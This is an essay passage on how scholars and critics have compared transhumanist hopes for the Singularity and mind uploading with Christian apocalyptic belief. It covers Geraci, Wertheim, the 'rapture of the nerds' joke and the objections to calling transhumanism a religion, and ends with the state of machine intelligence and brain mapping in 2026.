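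These omissions seem real. By Ali's account, Geraci had listed ethnicity, gender and class among the connections worth studying and then set most of them aside. Geraci accepted at least some of the criticism, since he and Robinson called it a "powerful remonstrance" and said it showed how much their field needed critical race theory. He had already begun working in India by then, and he later said Silicon Valley should not supply all the values behind AI.

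Ali also went much further, suggesting that Apocalyptic AI, together with warnings that AI might destroy humanity, is a strategy, "perhaps merely rhetorical", for preserving white dominance when others are contesting it. I find little support for this in his argument beyond the movement's make-up and a long chain of historical connections.

### A joke about believers

The phrase "the rapture of the nerds" jokingly compares the Singularity to the Rapture. Many American evangelicals believe that Christ will soon take living believers up into the air, before the troubles of the last days. In the joke, programmers expect to be taken up into a computer.

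Writers usually credit the "rapture of the nerds" joke to *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, but they quote it as "the Rapture for nerds". MacLeod is therefore a likely source of the idea, but less certainly of the exact phrase. The joke may also have been circulating already among people who argued about the Singularity online.

Ten years later the comparison had reached engineers. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a professional institute's magazine with more than 385,000 readers, published a special report on the Singularity. Glenn Zorpette's contribution was titled "Waiting for the Rapture", and Richard Jones's was "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture". According to Geraci, most of the contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the brain, but nearly all thought this was centuries away. Two essays, by the economist Robin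 Hanson and the novelist Vernor Vinge, were more favourable. Geraci took the report as proof that the profession regarded the Singularity as worth debating. That is a fair reading, although a magazine may also run a special report because its editors are impatient with a subject.

Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross then used the phrase as the title of a comic novel in 2012. Both had written about uploading before. In Stross's *Accelerando*, some of the machines use uploaded minds as currency, and in Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, uploading is central to a murder mystery at Walt Disney World. Geraci thought such stories helped spread Apocalyptic AI, even when the writers were making fun of it, because readers got used to the ideas.

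The joke refers to the rapture, which in its familiar form is a nineteenth-century Protestant doctrine, while Geraci's comparison is with ancient texts, most of which contain nothing like it. The rapture is the better match in one respect, because the raptured go to heaven without dying, as Moravec's patient does. But people who make the joke are mocking believers. They imply that believers are gullible, and that their belief is silly because it resembles one the listener already finds silly. Geraci wanted to explain where the promises came from and why they appealed to the public, and he said that they mattered "whether or not they are plausible".

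### Who cites whom

Oxford University Press advertised Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the book that followed his article, as "the first serious account" of this cyber-theology, although Wertheim, Noble and Davis had already written about it. Geraci's book clearly resembles Wertheim's, but that doesn't prove he got the idea from her.

| Work | Cites Wertheim? | Cites Noble? | Cites Davis? |
|---|---|---|---|
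| Geraci, 2008 article | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Geraci, 2010 article | no | yes | no |
| Geraci, 2010 book | unconfirmed | yes | unconfirmed |
| Geraci and Robinson, 2019 | no | no | no |
| Ali, 2019 | unconfirmed | yes | yes |
| O'Gieblyn, Epstein and Becker | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Thelot, 2026 | no | no | no |

Noble is the only one of the three whom Geraci clearly used. Geraci's 2010 article cites Noble in a note on the religious origins of Western technology. In another note, Geraci complained that commentators had missed the religious side of this writing. He named Stefan Helmreich, who had studied artificial life researchers, as the important exception and did not mention Wertheim. In their 2019 history of the field, Geraci and Robinson credit several theologians but none of the three 1990s authors.

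Geraci's account of how he began is consistent with this. As a graduate student planning a dissertation on religion, science and art, he chose robots because "everybody likes robots". Then he read Moravec, who promised immortality and the resurrection of the dead. The earlier writers he remembered were Anne Foerst and Anne Kull, who approached robots from Christian theology. Geraci may have forgotten some of what he read, and the two unconfirmed lists could still change this conclusion, but for now the evidence suggests a parallel between him and Wertheim rather than influence. Both had read Moravec, which may be enough to explain the similarity.

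The same caution applies to more recent writers. Meghan O'Gieblyn, an essayist who studied at an evangelical Bible college and then lost her faith, described in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) how Kurzweil's work seemed to offer her the promises of her former religion again. With that background, she would hardly have needed Wertheim to notice the resemblance. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argued in *Tech Agnostic* (2024) that technology has become a religion in need of reform. Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, attacked Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence and space settlement in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Epstein's and Becker's books share themes with Wertheim's work, but that isn't enough to show that she influenced them.

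Geraci's influence is clear in Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), which cites his 2008 article for its account of Moravec and Kurzweil. Thelot extends the comparison from hope to fear, with a misaligned superintelligence as the Antichrist, mass unemployment as the tribulation, and the researcher who solves alignment as the saviour. Thelot also restores the judgement that Geraci's four parts leave out, by asking who could afford salvation. This is close to Noble's complaint that the salvation on offer was never meant for everyone, but Thelot doesn't cite him. The essay is less convincing when it treats the warnings as mainly an expression of ancient anxieties and of little concern for policy, because their resemblance to religious prophecy can't establish how dangerous a machine is.

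Wertheim's documented influence is mostly on people who study virtual worlds. Aupers and Houtman named her in their work on Silicon Valley, and *Virtual reality as a ‘spiritual’ experience*, a paper in the cognitive science of religion, cites her for the observation that cyberpunk novels often equate virtual reality with heaven and escape from the body. This fits her book, which is a history of space and deals much less with machine intelligence.

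### Kevin Kelly changes heavens

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, was one of the enthusiasts Wertheim quoted. He had spoken of finding "soul-data" in silicon, which suited her argument well. In September 2026 he discussed singularities and raptures with the historian Nils Gilman, and by then he sounded more like a critic.

Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, published his account of the conversation in the week that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Kelly told him that there was "something to 'the rapture of the nerds'". People expected AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between", and he found this rather silly. (Gilman linked the phrase to Doctorow and Stross's novel, which is too late to be its source.)

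Kelly also argued that people can recognize a singularity only afterwards. Language was one, he said, but nobody noticed at the time. He added that if progress is exponential, the Singularity will always seem about to happen. The mathematics supports this, because shifting an exponential curve in time only multiplies it by a constant, so every point on it looks like the moment before take-off. But this is only an argument against using the shape of a curve to predict a date. Researchers can still test whether machines have passed people at a given kind of work, and that might happen before anyone agrees to call it a singularity.

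His "nothing in between" is also a little unfair to some of the people he had in mind. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction within the decade at more than ten percent, which is alarming but still leaves room for many futures that are neither heaven nor hell.

Gilman took his own explanation from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought that Marxism and fascism had tried to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring about the last judgement inside ordinary history. Gilman saw AI companies doing the same, with their chief executives as prophets. Kelly has been religious since a conversion in Jerusalem one Easter morning, but he does not believe in worldly utopias. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects things to get slightly and unevenly better while each improvement brings new problems. He told Gilman that paradise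 would bore him because there would be nothing left to do, and Wertheim had said much the same about eternity in a computer.

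## Objections to calling transhumanism a religion

Critics who compare transhumanism with Christianity often want the comparison to count against it. They seldom set the argument out in full, but it seems to need three premises:

1. Belief in uploading and the Singularity resembles Christian salvation in specific ways.
2. The resemblance exists because transhumanists inherited Christian ideas, or because both beliefs answer the same human need.
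3. This gives people a reason to doubt the belief.

Someone can accept only the first two claims. Geraci did roughly that, arguing for both but setting aside whether the predictions were accurate. The neuroscientist Gómez-Marín goes further in *The false religion of transhumanism*. He argues that transhumanism is a false religion disguised as a technological programme, and that this is a reason to reject it.

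### What counts as a religion

Most transhumanism isn't a religion if religion requires gods and worship. *Transhumanist Religious Experience* (Horváth and Lovász, 2026) quotes a slightly wider definition from the philosopher Boris Rähme, in which religion involves a desire for transcendence and a commitment to "supernatural entities or impersonal processes possessed of moral purpose". Rähme still concluded that transhumanism is a secular ideology. Kurzweil is probably the hardest case for him, because the Law of Accelerating Returns is an impersonal process and Kurzweil expects it to lead to a good future for the universe.

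Horváth and Lovász preferred the definition that the American philosopher and psychologist William James gave in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). James defined religion as what individuals feel, do and experience, alone, in relation to "whatever they may consider the divine". He held that churches and doctrines come later, and that mystical experience is at the centre of religion. Such experience has four marks: the person can't put it into words, seems to learn something from it, has it only briefly, and feels acted upon by a greater power. Horváth and Lovász concluded that transhumanism can function as a religion insofar as it produces experiences like these.

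One of Horváth and Lovász's main examples comes from the anthropologist Jon Bialecki, who quoted a Mormon transhumanist remembering an emergency during childbirth. She lay listening to the humming of "my beloved machines", which had saved her and her son. Horváth and Lovász see all of James's marks of mystical experience in this. Some are clearly there, but she doesn't seem to have had much trouble putting the experience into words. As a Mormon, she would also count as religious on almost any definition, so her story tells us little about the atheists who make up much of the movement.

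The wide definition also covers much else. It can count inhaling nitrous oxide as a religious experience, and James had one of his own most important insights after doing so. Horváth and Lovász wonder whether video conferencing might be an early transhumanist ritual, and they give environmentalism as another example of a "secular faith". They insist that the category has limits, and James's phrase about the divine does exclude most sporting events. But if transhumanism is a religion in the sense in which inhaling nitrous oxide can be religious, this doesn't make it much like Christianity, which is what the first premise is about.

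So the word "religion" matters less than it seems to, because Geraci's four-part comparison is right or wrong in its details whatever anyone calls the result. The comparison also applies to only part of the movement. Rähme separated "moderate" transhumanists, who like existing enhancement technologies and want better ones, from "profuse" ones, who speculate about hypothetical technologies and their effects on hypothetical people. Someone who wants a drug for failing memory is a moderate transhumanist and has no eschatology to compare with a religious one.

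The intellectual historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson went further than most, calling the whole movement both a secular faith and a new religious movement, the scholarly term for what other people call a cult. Horváth and Lovász objected that she also quoted with approval Geraci's phrase "technoreligion for the masses", which fits poorly with the idea of an exclusive sect.

### What transhumanists reply

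The angriest reply is *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* by a pseudonymous enthusiast, Singularity Utopia (2011). It argues that resembling a religion doesn't make transhumanism one, just as being fast doesn't make a car a cheetah, and that heart transplants improve people's lives enormously but are surgery, not miracles. The philosopher Messerly (2018), in *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, concedes that transhumanists want some of the same things as believers, including "infinite bliss", but says that they mean to get them by changing the world through science and technology.

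The cheetah argument works against anyone who infers a religion from one shared feature. It works less well against Geraci, who found several features that depend on one another. Still, transhumanism differs from religions such as Christianity because it invokes no supernatural agent and proposes a mechanism. Paul promised the Corinthians imperishable bodies without describing a procedure. Moravec described an operation, and a surgeon could in principle try the first step and find that it fails.

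Transhumanists also say that their predictions can fail. Singularity Utopia wrote for a website called Singularity-2045, whose name commits to a date. But religious groups have set dates too. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he didn't, some of them decided that the event had taken place in heaven. Transhumanists would distinguish themselves by giving up the prediction if 2045 passes without a Singularity, but nobody can know yet whether they will.

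A critic's post in The New Atlantis also argued that binding discipline is at the root of Biblical religion, so transhumanism is not the same thing under another name. This is a problem for Wertheim, who complained that the digital heaven came without obligations. The more important obligations are to Christianity, the less a heaven without them resembles the Christian one. She could answer that she always said the copy was poor, but then the first premise holds only for the rewards of salvation, not for the way of life that was supposed to lead to them.

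### Inheritance or fear of death

*Digital Theology*, by the philosopher Steinhart (2012), offers a way to concede that transhumanism has no God and still hold that it resembles a religion. Steinhart wrote that the eschatology of Moravec, Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler looks like a "demythologized version" of the Christian one, meaning that it drops the supernatural story and keeps the rest. The Singularity replaces the rapture, a long age of prosperity replaces the millennium, and technology takes the role of Jesus. History ends, or nearly ends, at the Omega Point, which Steinhart called a naturalized God. Tipler imagined it as an infinite computer, whereas for Kurzweil it is a limit that the universe approaches but never reaches.

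Steinhart thought it unsurprising that transhumanist ideas inherited something from Christianity, because they grew up in a Christian culture. But his comparison is looser than it looks. He likened digital eschatology to postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return after a golden age that Christians help to bring about, whereas the familiar rapture belongs to a rival view in which Christ comes before the golden age. He also found similarities to Hegel, the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin, Eastern Orthodoxy and process theology, which makes it hard to say which of these systems the ideas came from.

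He disagreed with Wertheim and Davis about the body, too. He read these writers as rejecting dualism and agreeing with Augustine that it is good for a mind to have a body, though they want a better one. This reading fits Kurzweil, who has written several books about keeping the natural body healthy, better than it fits Moravec, who admitted to a kind of dualism.

A transhumanist who said they took the ideas from a religion would be more direct evidence of inheritance. The biologist Julian Huxley, whom Horváth and Lovász credit with coining "transhumanism" in 1957, comes close, since he wanted a "religion without revelation". Tirosh-Samuelson added that his mother had been a pantheist and that his grandfather, T. H. Huxley, held unorthodox religious views. But T. H. Huxley coined the word "agnosticism", and pantheists don't usually believe in a last judgement, so the family seems unlikely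 to have passed on Christian eschatology.

Sherbert's doctoral dissertation, *Transhumanism* (2024), makes the strongest version of the claim, that the movement is a survival of Christian ideology in a "secular-scientific guise". Like Noble's history, this claim needs a comparison with a place that was never Christian.

Geraci gave an example from Japan. In Shinto, the spiritual power called kami can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some people prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Popular books on Japanese robotics mention these connections,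 but Geraci did not find their authors driven by religious impulses as Moravec and Kurzweil are. He concluded that religious background affects how people make and receive robots, and that the apocalyptic story is only one option.

Geraci was careful to note that for Mori everything has the Buddha-nature, and that Mori denied anyone could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. Some Japanese hold similar rituals for printing blocks, so a priest's presence in a robot factory may be weak evidence about attitudes to robots in particular. Japan also had labour shortages and decades of comics featuring friendly robots, either of which could help explain why people there welcomed robots.

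The bigger gap is that most of this evidence is about whether people like robots, while the second premise is about why people hope to live for ever in computers. A simpler explanation of that hope, which needs no theology, is that everybody is afraid of dying. *A history of transhumanist thought* quotes Benjamin Franklin, who was so curious about America's future that he wished to be preserved "with a few friends in a cask of Madeira" and revived a century later. His wish did not include a new world or a transformed body.

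If fear of death were enough to produce Apocalyptic AI, it should also be common in Japanese popular robotics, but Geraci found something different there. Perhaps fear of death explains why people want more life, while the Christian background helps explain why some of them expect it to arrive all at once, for everybody, with the dead restored. A survey asking Japanese and American engineers about uploading would test this much better than comparing popular books.

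### What an asteroid has in common with the apocalypse

Suppose astronomers predict that a large asteroid will strike the Earth on a particular date eleven years from now, bringing fire from the sky and leaving perhaps a few survivors in shelters. In the Book of Revelation, a great burning star falls on the rivers. A scholar could write a good article about the parallels, and could even show that the astronomers grew up in churches preoccupied with Revelation. Whether the asteroid hits would still depend on its orbit. Astronomers can test the prediction by measuring the asteroid's position on many nights and calculating its path, with a margin of error, to see whether it will meet the Earth.

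Rejecting their forecast because it sounds like Revelation would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. The third premise commits this fallacy if it means that uploading won't work because Christians had the idea first. Gómez-Marín also asks whether consciousness can be digitized and whether thought is simply problem-solving. Those questions could lead to real objections that don't depend on the comparison with religion.

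Horváth and Lovász report a similar principle from William James, who judged religious experiences by their "fruits, not roots", meaning their effects on a person's life rather than their causes. This principle protects transhumanists from being dismissed because of where their ideas came from, but it gives them little other support, since a belief in uploading could make someone braver and kinder and still be false. Horváth and Lovász themselves note that a hallucination can change a life.

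The critics do have a better reply, which is that a strong wish is a reason to examine the evidence harder. Probability theory shows why. After hearing a prediction, a listener's odds that it is true should be

odds before × (chance that people would predict this if it were true ÷ chance that they would predict it if it were false).

A prediction from people with no stake in the matter usually counts as evidence, because they are much more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. People who want something badly enough to predict it either way give the listener almost no evidence. Kurzweil has said that he will use technology to bring back his dead father, and he dates the Singularity to 2045, when he would be 97. It seems fair to give little weight to his confidence and look at his data instead.

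This is a weaker conclusion than critics usually want. If the fraction is equal to one, the believer's testimony isn't evidence for or against the claim. Evidence that doesn't depend on the believer's judgement is unaffected. The same reasoning also applies to critics, some of whom strongly want the claim to be false.

### Machine intelligence and uploading in 2026

Steinhart separated two arguments that enthusiasts tend to treat as one. The first is that computing power will grow until machines can process more information than a human body does, and that such machines can have minds. The second is that techniques for reading brains will improve until someone can transfer a person's mental structure to a machine, and that the machine will then be that person. The first argument could succeed completely even if the second failed, so the data for each must be examined separately.

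In 2012 the main technical objection to machine minds was that progress follows an S-shaped curve and would level off too early. The enthusiasts' better answer was that progress might pass the human level before leveling off.

That answer looks much stronger now. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reported that dozens of people had compiled it within about a day and that several independent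 checking programs had accepted it. None of this checking depended on what Alpöge hoped for from AI, or on whether those hopes resembled a religion.

This shows that machines can contribute to mathematics at the highest level, which people had long doubted. It doesn't establish that Claude has a mind in Steinhart's sense, and it isn't the Singularity, which also requires change too fast to foresee. But critics who treat powerful machine intelligence as a fantasy like the heavenly city are now out of date.

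Uploading is in a very different state, because modelling a human brain "remains out of reach", according to Januszewski and Jain in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). In September 2026 they announced the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, made by Google Research, the Janelia Research Campus and other collaborators. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. AI already does much of the reconstruction, but people still spend years checking the results.

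Steinhart found too little past data to extrapolate from, but there is slightly more now. In 2020 the largest map covered half a fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons, and the record has grown more than sixfold in six years. At that rate a map of a human brain would arrive in about 2068, though this estimate rests on only two data points and better AI could shorten the wait. A wiring diagram is also not a working mind. In *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, the podcasters Hughes and Eisikovits discuss a simulated fly connectome that walks and grooms in a virtual body. The simulation is impressive, but it was not meant to show whether a particular fly had survived.

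It is disputed whether a person would survive being uploaded or only be copied. Steinhart compared uploading to a teleporter that scans and destroys a traveller on Earth and builds an exact copy on Mars. In a 2009 survey that he cites, philosophers split about evenly on whether the traveller survives. This is a problem for the claim that transhumanist predictions can fail. Engineers could discover that a scan doesn't work, but if it did work, the copy would remember the patient's life and sincerely report having survived, whether or not the patient had died. No observation could settle the question. On this one point belief in uploading is rather like belief in an afterlife, though because of a puzzle about personal identity and not because of its Christian ancestry.

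### Does a longer life have to be earned?

Wertheim's complaint about immortality without obligations survives all this, because it doesn't depend on whether uploading would work.

One reply is that nobody has to earn a longer life. Doctors prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia without asking whether the patient has been a good person, and most people would be appalled if they did ask. Transplant programmes come closest to making patients earn treatment, since many have asked people with alcoholic liver disease to stop drinking first. But organs are scarce, and the usual justification is that the new liver should last, not that sober people deserve to live. If Wertheim objects to uploading only because it offers more life to people who haven't earned it, her objection applies to antibiotics too.

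Christians have disagreed about whether even heaven must be earned. Luther and the other Protestant reformers taught that nobody can earn salvation, and that good works follow from it as a response. Wertheim took her standard from Dante instead. By Luther's standard, unearned salvation is much less objectionable, although he certainly expected the saved to behave differently afterwards.

She could restate the complaint in those terms and say that uploading requires nothing of people even in return. But it matters which transhumanists she means. Horváth and Lovász cite a survey of transhumanist schools that attributes "ethical individualism" to the Extropians and utilitarian, humanist or religious ethics to several others. The Extropians were her example, so she may have generalized from the group that suited her argument best. Michael LaTorra, a Buddhist transhumanist, compared the movement's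 aims to the bodhisattva vow to save all beings, with the restriction that the beings should agree to it. In the early 2000s transhumanists were advising newcomers to live healthily and arrange to be frozen, but also to widen access to the technologies and reduce the risk of human extinction.

Some transhumanists have even reintroduced the idea that admission to an afterlife depends on conduct, though their version is an odd basis for ethics. Steinhart explains that if our universe is a simulation, whoever runs it might promote some of us to a higher level of reality after death, so it would be prudent to behave in ways that improve our chances. The simulators might be living in a simulation too, which would give them the same reason to behave well.

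Uploading would also create obligations that Christians have never had to consider. Hughes and Eisikovits discuss the suffering of digital minds and people's responsibility for the copies they make. If a copy can suffer, someone who makes ten copies of themselves is responsible for ten people.

None of this shows that transhumanists behave better than Wertheim feared. Like Christians, they can profess a duty without fulfilling it, and she had no study of their conduct to draw on. Her complaint is fairest where transhumanists offer their ideas as a replacement for religion, because the founder of a religion, unlike a cardiologist, can't reasonably leave the question of how to live to others. Geraci notes that Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion.
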